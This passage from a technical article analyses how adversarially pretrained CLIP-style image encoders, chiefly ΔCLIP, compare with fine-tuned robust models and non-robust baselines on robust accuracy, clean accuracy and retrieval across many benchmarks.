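These changes are often easy to see, and none of them uses the model's gradients. For each model, Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the alteration, and averaged it over the six kinds. Plotting this rate against the number of training images x gave the fit

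$$\mathrm{ASR}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}x,$$

so ten times as many images go with a success rate 3.16 percentage points lower. Between ImageNet-1K and a dataset of 1.4 billion images, the predicted rate falls from about 36% to 27%.

Much of that apparent benefit probably comes from model size, because people tend to train large models on large datasets. The correlation between the two was 0.59 (on a scale where 1 is perfect). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, they got

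$$\mathrm{ASR}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}x_{\mathrm{data}}-12.53\,\log_{10}x_{\mathrm{model}},$$

where $x_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the number of parameters. Tenfold more data now lowers the success rate by less than half a point, and tenfold more parameters by 12.5. With only 36 models, which also differ in architecture and training method, this split is rough.

The choice of images seems to matter as well. The largest DINOv2 was the most robust model, with a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Google's SigLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on about 155 times as many images, nearly matched it. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the size of their datasets, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of web data. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, though, those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

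None of this shows resistance to the attacks used to test AdvXL, and Zimmerli and colleagues call for repeating the work with gradient-based methods. The results for ordinary CLIP are discouraging, since OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has almost no robust accuracy even at a perturbation size of 2/255, despite training on 400 million image-text pairs.

When AdvXL moved ViT-L/16 from ImageNet-1K to the tenfold larger ImageNet-21K, with the number of samples seen in training fixed, the success rate of PGD-20 fell from 26.9% to 26.0%. This drop is on the same measure as the 0.46 points, but the attacks are too different for a direct comparison. Still, even with adversarial training, a larger pool of images did little until the model also trained on it for longer.

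## How ΔCLIP was trained and how robust it is reported to be

AdvXL pretrained its image encoders on captioned web images but switched to ImageNet's labels for the last stages, which used larger images and a stronger attack. ΔCLIP goes through similar stages but trains on web images and captions in all of them. Because it is never trained to classify a fixed list of categories, it keeps CLIP's zero-shot abilities.

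Wang and colleagues presented ΔCLIP in January 2025 as the first half of Double Visual Defense. The second half trains a vision-language assistant on attacked images, with ΔCLIP as its image encoder. In their tests, ΔCLIP is far more robust than TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 on almost every dataset. But it differs from those two models in much more than its starting point, and the paper does little to show which differences account for the added robustness.

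### An attack on the whole batch

During training, PGD alters every image in a batch at once. Let $\tilde s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the attacked image $x_i+\delta_i$ and the caption $t_j$. Apart from a constant factor, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\dots,\|\delta_N\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tilde s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\tilde s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde s_{ki}/\tau}}\right],$$

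where θ stands for the weights of the image encoder. The text encoder stays frozen, as in AdvXL, whose web pretraining used the same objective.

The attack can raise this loss in two ways. In the first term, it can move an image away from its own caption and towards other captions in the batch. The second term compares each caption with all the attacked images, so the attack can also make another image a better match for that caption.

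In the earlier two-pair batch, PGD altered only the dog photo, and the loss rose from 0.154 to 0.654. PGD could also alter the pizza photo, lowering its similarity to the pizza caption from 0.4 to 0.25 and raising its similarity to the dog caption from 0.2 to 0.35. This change alone would also raise the loss to 0.654, but the two changes together raise it to 1.362, more than two separate increases of 0.5 would. The extra increase comes from the captions' side of the loss. The dog caption now has a similarity of 0.15 with the dog photo and 0.35 with the pizza photo, and both attacks contributed to that difference.

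Someone attacking the finished zero-shot classifier can alter only one image, and the list of category texts is fixed, so the second term doesn't apply. In that respect, ΔCLIP trains against a broader attack than it faces in tests.

As in AdvXL's pretraining, the wrong captions change with every batch. A batch might mention several dog breeds or car models, and PGD can push a photo towards the most similar wrong caption, so the encoder has to learn differences that remain detectable under attack. This probably helps on datasets with closely related categories.

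### Small images, then a larger radius

ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14, the same architecture as the smaller of AdvXL's two largest models. Its training on DataComp-1B has three stages:

| Stage | Samples seen | Image size | Patches | Attack | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 112 × 112 | 64 | PGD-2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 512 million | 224 × 224 | 256 | PGD-3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 128 million | 336 × 336 | 576 | PGD-4 | 8/255 |

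The first stage makes about four passes through the dataset and accounts for 89% of the samples seen in training. The second stage covers the equivalent of 40% of the dataset, and the third covers 10%. Wang and colleagues took this staged approach from CLIPA and AdvXL.

ΔCLIP's first stage matches that of AdvXL's ViT-H/14, except that AdvXL's images were only 84 pixels wide. Wang, Li and colleagues had found that going below 112 pixels lowers robustness, so ΔCLIP's larger images may have helped. ΔCLIP's later stages are also longer than AdvXL's, with 13 times as many samples at 224 pixels and 20 times as many at 336. Wang and colleagues don't explain these numbers. One likely reason for the longer training is that AdvXL only had to be robust on ImageNet's categories, for which it had labels, while ΔCLIP had to be robust on whatever web captions describe.

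The paper explains that the final image size matches the input of LLaVA-1.5, the assistant it builds on. The last stage also doubles the attack radius, so ΔCLIP finishes training against larger changes than the 4/255 used to test it. To reach the new radius in four steps, PGD has to move a colour value by at least 2/255 at each step.

### Two kinds of caption

Wang and colleagues mix DataComp-1B's original web captions one to one with synthetic captions from Recap-DataComp-1B, which an AI model based on Llama 3 wrote for the same images. They do this to give the image encoder richer language to learn from.

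Web and synthetic captions can carry different information. For a photo from a car advertisement, the web caption might give the model ("2012 Audi A5, one owner"), while a synthetic caption might describe the colour and surroundings ("a silver coupe parked on a wet street beside a brick wall"). An encoder that has to match both captions under attack needs robust cues for the model, colour and surroundings. Web captions can also be irrelevant to the picture, in which case the encoder learns little from them.

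ΔCLIP's training also includes a captioning loss from CoCa, an earlier image-text model. A text decoder uses the image encoder's output to predict the caption one word at a time. For an image x with a caption of words $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{cap}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\big(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x\big).$$

OpenAI dropped word-by-word caption prediction as CLIP's main training task because it was slow, but it can still be useful as an addition to the contrastive loss. The contrastive loss alone only requires an encoder to capture enough detail to tell one caption from the others in the batch, while predicting the whole caption requires more.

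Wang and colleagues say that the captioning loss improved clean accuracy and robustness in early experiments, but they don't report the results. Their published objective contains only the contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much weight the captioning loss has, or whether PGD also maximizes it.

### What "from scratch" covers

Wang and colleagues' description of their pretraining as "from scratch" can only apply to the image encoder, because they first trained the text encoder on clean data, using the same schedule, and then froze it. Ordinary images therefore helped determine each caption's vector before the adversarial training began. A CLIP-style text encoder normally learns together with an image encoder, so the clean run presumably also produced a non-robust image encoder. Such an encoder would make a good comparison for ΔCLIP, but the paper reports no results for one.

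The April 2025 version of the paper doesn't state which weights ΔCLIP's image encoder started from, but they were most likely random. Wang and colleagues contrast their method with ones that adapt a pretrained CLIP, and write that adversarial training begins at the start of CLIP's pretraining. The long first stage on small images also looks like a full pretraining run, and AdvXL's image encoders had started without pretrained weights.

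The public releases don't establish whether ΔCLIP was trained from scratch. The short description posted with its weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, calls the model "adversarially pre-trained" but doesn't specify any starting weights. In their official code repository, Wang and colleagues describe the code as a way to produce robust vision-language models like LLaVA and don't mention how ΔCLIP's training began.

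If the image encoder did start from the clean run, ΔCLIP's training would be very long adversarial fine-tuning. ΔCLIP was trained on 5.76 billion attacked samples in total, more than 2,000 times as many as TeCoA-4 or FARE-4. The comparison with those models would then be better evidence about the effect of the amount and variety of adversarial training than about the effect of its starting point.

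The frozen text encoder was not adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on text to future research, while *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP also needs a robust text encoder.

### Robust accuracy on 15 datasets

Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy at 4/255 using the *Robust CLIP* protocol but their own random selection of images, so the figures below aren't directly comparable with that paper's. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, and the means are simple averages of the 15 rows.

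| Dataset | Content | ΔCLIP | TeCoA-4 | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 categories of photo | 60.0 | 42.5 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photos of the same categories | 49.4 | 30.6 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-A | photos that ordinary classifiers got wrong | 21.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-R | artistic renditions | 81.5 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 57.4 | 34.3 | 30.9 |
| ObjectNet | household objects in unusual positions | 42.9 | 13.1 | 9.7 |
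| Caltech101 | general objects | 80.4 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 88.0 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photos, 10 categories | 68.0 | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photos, 100 categories | 43.8 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| DTD | textures | 45.4 | 16.8 | 17.3 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 5.0 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| FGVC Aircraft | aircraft models | 30.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Flowers | flower species | 66.8 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
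| Pets | cat and dog breeds | 78.6 | 55.2 | 50.8 |
| Mean | | 54.6 | 25.0 | 23.8 |

ΔCLIP leads on 14 of the 15 datasets, and its mean is more than twice that of either fine-tuned model. With 1,000 images per dataset, the standard error of each figure is at most 1.6 points. The smallest of these leads is 16.4 points, on Caltech101, so chance can't explain any of them. On ImageNet the lead is 17.5 points, which the paper's abstract rounds up to about 20.

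The largest lead is on Stanford Cars, where ΔCLIP is almost seven times as accurate as FARE-4. The attack lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by only about 4 points, from 91.7% on clean images, a surprisingly small loss for a task with 196 closely related categories. Most of the cues ΔCLIP uses to recognise cars, perhaps including body shape, must be harder to erase than the shade of the grille in the earlier example.

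Under attack, ΔCLIP still misclassifies nearly four out of five ImageNet-A photos and more than two thirds of the aircraft photos.

On EuroSAT, ΔCLIP comes last of the three. The dataset has ten kinds of land use, so random guessing would score about 10%, close to FARE-4's 11.1%. A model that gave every image the same answer could do about as well, since no attack could change its answer. TeCoA-4 and ΔCLIP score below chance, so the attacks usually succeed in steering them to a wrong category. None of the three has useful robustness here, so their order matters little. Types of farmland seen from above differ mostly in colour and fine texture, which a small change to the pixels may disguise.

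### How far overfitting can explain the lead

Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 do poorly because they overfit to ImageNet. Overfitting might explain part of ΔCLIP's lead on other datasets, but not its lead on ImageNet itself, where overfitting should help the fine-tuned models. ΔCLIP never used ImageNet's labels, yet it is 17.5 points more robust there than TeCoA-4. The two models are almost equally accurate on clean ImageNet photos (74.8% and 74.9%), so ΔCLIP's lead under attack doesn't come from being a better classifier in general.

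The likeliest reason is that TeCoA-4's adversarial training was too short. Swin-L, which trained on 150 times as many ImageNet samples and no web images, is about as robust there as ΔCLIP. (It faced the full AutoAttack, so the comparison is approximate.)

On the 14 other datasets, ΔCLIP's mean lead over TeCoA-4 grows to 30.4 points. Overfitting and the difference in web data may each explain some of the increase.

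Comparing ΔCLIP with AdvXL gives a rough idea of how much ImageNet's labels help a web-pretrained model. After fine-tuning on those labels, AdvXL's ViT-H/14 was about 9 points more accurate than ΔCLIP on clean ImageNet photos and 10 points more robust, even under the full AutoAttack. The two models differ in other details, but they have the same architecture and almost the same amount of web pretraining.

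### Other differences from the fine-tuned models

The starting point is only one of the differences between ΔCLIP and its two rivals:

| | ΔCLIP | TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-H/14 | ViT-L/14 |
| Final image size | 336 × 336 | 224 × 224 |
| Web data | DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion pairs | OpenAI's 400 million pairs |
| Attacked training images | 5.76 billion samples from the web | about 2.6 million samples from ImageNet |
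| Text in adversarial training | web and synthetic captions | category names (TeCoA-4) or none (FARE-4) |
| Loss | contrastive and captioning | classification (TeCoA-4) or distance from the original vectors (FARE-4) |
| Final training radius | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attack in training | PGD-2, then PGD-3 and PGD-4 | PGD-10 |

Only the number of attack steps clearly favours the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that varies the model size, image size, dataset, captions or radius while keeping the rest of ΔCLIP's training fixed. Their remark about the captioning loss comes closest to such a test.

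The difference in image size probably matters little on ImageNet, since in earlier results, testing ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its ℓ∞ robustness by only 1.7 points. It may matter more for recognizing car and aircraft models, because a larger image preserves their small details.

The training radius could have a larger effect. When FARE's training radius rose from 2/255 to 4/255, its robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by 18.0 points on ImageNet and 7.7 on Stanford Cars. For TeCoA, the gains were 6.8 and 2.0 points. But this change only raised the training radius to match the test radius, while ΔCLIP's last stage goes beyond it, which may help less. The paper reports no zero-shot results for ΔCLIP without that stage.

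The web data clearly matters for Stanford Cars. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M without any attacks, reaches 89.6% clean accuracy, compared with 77.9% for OpenAI's model of the same size. TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 started from OpenAI's weaker performance on cars, and fine-tuning lowered their accuracy further. FARE-4's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 63.8%, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so it could not have come near ΔCLIP's 88.0%.

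The best evidence on model size comes from a smaller ΔCLIP, which Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested in *Beyond False Stability*, a study of test-time defences. They used PGD-100 at 4/255 on eight datasets: Caltech101, Pets, Flowers, Stanford Cars, Aircraft, DTD, EuroSAT and UCF101. The smaller ΔCLIP averaged 49.86% robust accuracy, compared with 25.86% for FARE-4.

Wang and colleagues' test includes seven of these datasets. On those seven, ΔCLIP's ViT-H/14 averaged 56.4% and FARE-4 averaged 24.4%, a difference of 32 points. FARE-4 scores about the same in both tests, which suggests that the tests are roughly comparable despite the different attacks and the extra dataset. If so, ΔCLIP keeps about three quarters of its lead when it uses a ViT-L encoder like FARE-4's.

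The image size was probably equal too. Hugging Face has a ΔCLIP model whose name specifies an L/14 architecture and 224-pixel images, and this is presumably the model that Malik and colleagues used. Its page gives no training schedule, and the description still refers to the larger model. If the smaller model followed the same schedule but stopped before the 336-pixel stage, it never trained at 8/255 either, and the radius couldn't explain its lead.

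Malik and colleagues also measured how far adding random noise to an image moves its vector. In an ordinary CLIP model, strong noise moves the vectors of attacked images much farther than those of clean ones. They take this as a sign that the attack has pushed the vectors into small regions that noise easily disrupts. In the smaller ΔCLIP and in FARE-4, the vectors of clean and attacked images move by similar amounts, as one would expect if adversarial training had removed those regions.

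The same experiments show how much robust accuracy depends on what the attacker knows. Adding strong noise to every image raised an ordinary CLIP's accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5%, above the smaller ΔCLIP's 49.86%. But the attack was designed against the model without the noise, and an attacker who expected the noise could allow for it. ΔCLIP's robustness comes from its weights, which an attack on the model already takes into account.

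The smaller ΔCLIP is similar to FARE-4 in size and image resolution, but differs in its web data, captions, losses and amount of adversarial training. Isolating the effect of the starting point would require an ordinary CLIP model pretrained on DataComp-1B and then fine-tuned on attacked images with ΔCLIP's captions and losses. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) takes a step in this direction by fine-tuning CLIP on attacked web images and their texts instead of the usual labelled ImageNet photos.

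## How close ΔCLIP comes to non-robust models on clean images

Wang and colleagues write that their models gain robustness "at little-to-no cost in clean data performance". This is roughly true compared with OpenAI's CLIP, their main non-robust baseline. But an ordinary CLIP-style model with ΔCLIP's architecture, trained on the same web images, is 7 points more accurate on ImageNet and 37 points more accurate on ImageNet-A.

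### Against OpenAI's CLIP

One version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 takes 336-pixel images, as ΔCLIP does. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on clean images, in percent, for these two models and for FARE-4, the fine-tuned alternative.

| Dataset | ΔCLIP | OpenAI CLIP, 336 pixels | Difference | FARE-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8 | 76.6 | −1.8 | 70.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.7 | 70.9 | −4.2 | 62.2 |
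| ImageNet-A | 46.1 | 77.5 | −31.4 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 91.3 | 89.1 | +2.2 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 61.0 | +7.3 | 56.7 |
| ObjectNet | 63.3 | 71.7 | −8.4 | 43.9 |
| **Mean of these six** | 68.4 | 74.5 | −6.1 | 56.3 |
| Caltech101 | 85.1 | 83.4 | +1.7 | 84.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 91.7 | 79.4 | +12.3 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 94.9 | +0.2 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 74.4 | +3.7 | 55.2 |
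| DTD | 60.0 | 55.7 | +4.3 | 43.8 |
| EuroSAT | 37.8 | 61.4 | −23.6 | 18.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 40.3 | 33.3 | +7.0 | 22.0 |
| Flowers | 77.0 | 78.2 | −1.2 | 58.0 |
| Pets | 92.1 | 93.6 | −1.5 | 87.1 |
| **Mean of these nine** | 73.0 | 72.7 | +0.3 | 56.6 |

Over all 15 datasets, ΔCLIP averages 71.2%, OpenAI's model 73.4% and FARE-4 56.4%. Almost all of the 2.2-point gap between ΔCLIP and OpenAI's model comes from ImageNet-A. Without that dataset, ΔCLIP averages 73.0% and OpenAI's model 73.1%.

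The near-tie on the last nine datasets is partly luck, because a large loss on EuroSAT cancels a large gain on Stanford Cars. ΔCLIP classifies more than a third fewer of EuroSAT's satellite images correctly than OpenAI's CLIP does. The gain on Stanford Cars probably comes from the web data, since OpenCLIP's LAION-400M model also does well there.

ΔCLIP beats that OpenCLIP model, Wang and colleagues' other non-robust baseline, by 3.6 points on the six ImageNet-type datasets and roughly matches it on the other nine. But the OpenCLIP model is smaller, takes 224-pixel images and was trained on less than a third as many image-text pairs.

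### A non-robust model of the same size

*CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) describes a much closer match, a non-robust ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B. Like ΔCLIP, the model was trained on progressively larger images, ending at 336 pixels. It reached 81.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP's *Benchmark Results* lists the same figure.

Li, Wang and Xie also trained a ViT-L/14 on the same data, which helps separate the effect of model size from that of data. All the models in the table take 336-pixel images.

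| Model | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 61.0 | 71.7 | 74.5 |
| CLIPA-v2, ViT-L/14 | 80.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 | 93.3 | 70.9 | 73.1 | 78.1 |
| CLIPA-v2, ViT-H/14 | 81.8 | 75.6 | 82.7 | 94.4 | 72.8 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 |

ΔCLIP trails the non-robust ViT-H/14 on all six datasets, by 12.4 points on average, or 7.5 without ImageNet-A. It also trails the smaller CLIPA-v2 model on all six.

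On ImageNet, ΔCLIP scores only 1.8 points below OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, but that model is older and smaller. Newer data and training methods put CLIPA-v2's ViT-L/14 3.7 points ahead of OpenAI's, and moving to ViT-H/14 adds another 1.5. ΔCLIP also has the larger architecture and newer data, which together are worth about 5.2 points. It trails CLIPA-v2's ViT-H/14, which shares these advantages, by 7.0 points.

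### Does OpenAI's private data explain ImageNet-A?

Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's private training data may give its CLIP an advantage on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP scores 46.1% on this benchmark, close to the 46.5% of OpenCLIP's LAION-400M model.

But ΔCLIP was trained on DataComp-1B, not LAION-400M. CLIPA-v2's ViT-H/14, trained on the same data, scores 82.7%, higher than OpenAI's model. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, also trained on DataComp-1B, reaches 69.6% at 224 pixels, close to the 70.8% of OpenAI's 224-pixel version. LAION-400M seems to prepare models unusually poorly for ImageNet-A, but DataComp-1B prepares them well, so most of ΔCLIP's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-A must come from how it was trained.

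The effect of image size suggests a reason. Li, Wang and Xie tested their ViT-H/14 before and after its final training stage on 336-pixel images. The table compares the gain from that stage with how far ΔCLIP trails the finished model, in percentage points.

| Dataset | CLIPA-v2's gain from the 336-pixel stage | ΔCLIP's deficit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 5.8 | 36.6 |
| ObjectNet | 3.3 | 14.1 |
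| ImageNet-V2 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.3 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The more a dataset benefits from larger images, the more accuracy ΔCLIP loses on it. Larger images mainly add fine detail, which a robust encoder can't rely on as much. Sketches and paintings can often be recognised from their outlines, which are harder for an attack to disguise. This fits the idea of an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With only six datasets, the pattern is suggestive at best. Differences in dataset difficulty could also explain it, since ΔCLIP does worst on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

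### Adjusting for samples and captions

CLIPA-v2's ViT-H/14 is an imperfect comparison for ΔCLIP. Both models were trained on 512 million and then 128 million samples in their last two stages, but the first stage used 12.8 billion samples for CLIPA-v2 and 5.12 billion for ΔCLIP. CLIPA-v2 was also trained only on web captions, while half of ΔCLIP's captions were synthetic. Both differences probably favour CLIPA-v2 on ImageNet.

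An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of what the extra samples are worth. When Li, Wang and Xie trained a ViT-H/14 on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion pairs, going from 2.56 billion to 12.8 billion samples in the first stage raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.1% to 77.9%. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of samples, having 2.5 times as many is worth

$$3.8\times\frac{\log 2.5}{\log 5}\approx 2.2\ \text{points}.$$

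This probably overstates ΔCLIP's disadvantage, because its first-stage images were 112 pixels wide and CLIPA-v2's were only 84. Raising the width from 70 to 84 pixels improved CLIPA-v2 by 0.4 points.

Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), whose project produced the synthetic captions, tested their effect directly in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* by training a non-robust ViT-B/16 on different mixtures of web and synthetic captions. The model reached 69.7% on ImageNet with web captions alone, 67.2% with an equal mixture, and only 36.0% with synthetic captions alone.

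One of their examples suggests why. The web caption of a bird photo is "Western Kingbird", while the synthetic caption describes the bird's colours and its perch but leaves out the name that a zero-shot classifier needs.

Subtracting 2.2 points for the samples and 2.5 for the captions would shrink ΔCLIP's deficit on ImageNet from 7.0 points to 2.3, but that is probably too large a correction. Besides its larger first-stage images, ΔCLIP had an additional captioning loss, which Wang and colleagues say helped clean accuracy. A bigger model may also lose less from synthetic captions than a ViT-B/16 does. Adversarial training therefore probably lowered ΔCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by between 2 and 7 points, and part of that drop may come from its last stage, which used the larger radius of 8/255.

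These adjustments can't account for the gap on ImageNet-A. CLIPA-v2's ViT-L/14 scored 73.2% on that benchmark before its 336-pixel stage, 27 points higher than ΔCLIP, even though it is a smaller network and used smaller images.

### Matching images with captions

Wang and colleagues also tested retrieval. In text retrieval, the model ranks all the captions by how well they match an image, and in image retrieval, it ranks all the images by how well they match a caption. The score, called recall at 1, is the percentage of searches in which a correct match comes first. The two test sets, COCO and Flickr30k, have several human-written captions for each photo, so text retrieval has more than one correct answer and its scores are higher than those for image retrieval.

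ΔCLIP does very well on clean images. The table compares it with FARE-4, OpenAI's CLIP and three other non-robust models, two of which also learned from synthetic captions.

| Model | Synthetic captions | COCO, image | COCO, text | Flickr30k, image | Flickr30k, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | no | 37.1 | 58.0 | 67.3 | 87.4 |
| FARE-4, ViT-L/14 | no | 34.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 | 77.6 |
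| CLIPA-v2, ViT-H/14 | no | 49.2 | 67.2 | 76.3 | 90.3 |
| Recap-CLIP, ViT-L/16 | 20% | 46.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 89.9 |
| CLIPS, best model | yes | 57.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 96.6 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 50% | 49.2 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 90.7 |

In retrieval, ΔCLIP beats OpenAI's CLIP by 3 to 12 points and is level with CLIPA-v2. Its synthetic captions give it an advantage, though, so these scores don't show that adversarial training leaves retrieval unharmed. Synthetic captions slightly hurt classification but help retrieval, because the captions in COCO and Flickr30k also describe scenes. In the ViT-B/16 experiment, training on an equal mixture of synthetic and original captions raised COCO scores by 5.0 points for image retrieval and 4.6 for text retrieval, and Flickr30k scores by 3.7 and 1.7. If CLIPA-v2 gained as much from the same mixture, it would lead ΔCLIP by 1 to 5 points on each test.

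Li, Tu and colleagues trained non-robust models, called Recap-CLIP, on the recaptioned data. The one in the table reaches 74.2% on ImageNet, compared with ΔCLIP's 74.8%, and is slightly worse at retrieval. Its image encoder has 303 million parameters, compared with 631 million for a ViT-H/14 like ΔCLIP's, and it trained for less than half as many samples, on images of at most 224 pixels. On these tests, the adversarially trained ΔCLIP is therefore about as good as a non-robust model with half its size and half its training.

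In *CLIPS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained non-robust models of up to ViT-H size on DataComp-1B with both kinds of caption. Their best model beats ΔCLIP by 8 points in both directions of COCO retrieval. Both projects also trained a text decoder to predict captions, so CLIPS might seem the ideal baseline for ΔCLIP.

However, much of CLIPS's lead comes from using the synthetic captions better. Liu and colleagues found that shortening these captions improved retrieval, so CLIPS takes one random sentence from each and matches the image with both that sentence and the web caption. Even a ViT-L trained this way scores 75.5% in text retrieval on COCO, compared with 66.0% for Recap-CLIP's ViT-L/16. The 8 points are therefore better read as an upper limit on how much adversarial training lowers ΔCLIP's retrieval score.

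### Cars, aircraft and tiny photos

The CLIPA-v2 paper has no results for the nine datasets outside the ImageNet group. The nearest substitute is OpenCLIP's non-robust ViT-H/14, which was trained on 32 billion samples from LAION-2B at 224 pixels. LAION's *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* gives the ViT-H/14's accuracy on five of the nine. The last column shows how far FARE-4 falls below OpenAI's 224-pixel ViT-L/14, the model it was fine-tuned from.

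| Dataset | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP's deficit | FARE-4's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 93.5 | 91.7 | 1.8 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 95.1 | 2.3 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 78.1 | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| Caltech101 | 85.0 | 85.1 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 42.8 | 40.3 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Mean | 80.7 | 78.1 | 2.6 | 12.4 |

ΔCLIP's average deficit here is about a fifth of FARE-4's. The true deficit may be somewhat larger, because this OpenCLIP model is a weaker baseline than CLIPA-v2, scoring only 78.0% on ImageNet and 59.2% on ImageNet-A. But even if the deficit were a few points larger, it would still be well below FARE-4's.

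Adversarial pretraining has a smaller advantage on the ImageNet-type datasets, where FARE-4 averages 15.8 points below its starting model and ΔCLIP averages 12.4 points below CLIPA-v2. On ImageNet itself, FARE-4 loses only 4.7 points. It benefited from training on ImageNet's photos, but it is also much less robust than ΔCLIP on that dataset.

ΔCLIP never trained specifically on ImageNet, so overfitting to ImageNet can't explain its losses on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, though it can explain why training on web images helps most on datasets unlike ImageNet.

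An inherent trade-off explains those losses more easily, but it should also have hurt ΔCLIP at distinguishing closely related categories, such as models of car or aircraft, where ΔCLIP trails by only about 2 points. The EuroSAT result fits a trade-off better, because ΔCLIP is more than 20 points behind every non-robust model that Wang and colleagues tested there, even though those models are smaller.

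The remaining losses could also reflect a lack of capacity. A network that has to recognise every attacked version of an image has a harder task than one trained only on the original, so it may need more parameters or longer training to reach the same clean accuracy. AdvXL's clean accuracy rose with both, but it's unclear whether scaling would close the gap or improve robust and non-robust models equally.

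### Which baseline to use

Comparing ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP makes sense because Wang and colleagues want to protect systems that people use, and LLaVA and many similar assistants use OpenAI's image encoder. The matched CLIPA-v2 model is public but much less popular, with about 1,200 downloads listed on UCSC-VLAA's *CLIPA* page on Hugging Face. For someone who already runs OpenAI's CLIP, the loss that matters is the one from switching to ΔCLIP, which is small on most of the 15 datasets. The comparison is also fair to FARE and TeCoA, which started from OpenAI's weights.

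Still, Wang and colleagues exaggerate a little when they call their models "drop-in replacements for vanilla CLIP and LLaVA in many cases". ΔCLIP's image encoder has about twice as many parameters as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and needs about twice the computation per image. Its vectors also don't match those of OpenAI's text encoder, so a search engine that stored OpenAI's image vectors would have to recompute them all. FARE-4 fits into an existing system more easily, because it has the same architecture as its starting model and was trained to keep its vectors close to that model's.

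OpenAI's CLIP is a weak standard for someone choosing a new encoder. *Benchmark Results* lists a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, a larger filtered dataset, at 84.4% on ImageNet, nearly 10 points above ΔCLIP. *OpenVision* (2025) describes a ViT-L/14 that matches or beats OpenAI's 336-pixel model inside a LLaVA-type assistant. *OpenVision 2* (2025) reports that this ViT-L/14 was trained on the recaptioned version of DataComp-1B, which also supplied ΔCLIP's images and synthetic captions. A developer can therefore get a better ordinary encoder than OpenAI's from the same public data, so choosing ΔCLIP would mean giving up more clean accuracy than Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests.

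## AdvFLYP and fine-tuning on web image-text pairs

If ΔCLIP's advantage over the fine-tuned models comes from web images and captions, fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on them should help too, without training from scratch. Xing, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, published in April 2026. Their method, AdvFLYP (Adversarially Finetune Like You Pretrain), beats TeCoA by only about 3 points in both clean and robust accuracy.

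### Resuming CLIP's training under attack

AdvFLYP is based on FLYP, a method for non-adversarial fine-tuning. The FLYP paper found that CLIP performs better on unfamiliar images when fine-tuning keeps the contrastive loss from pretraining.

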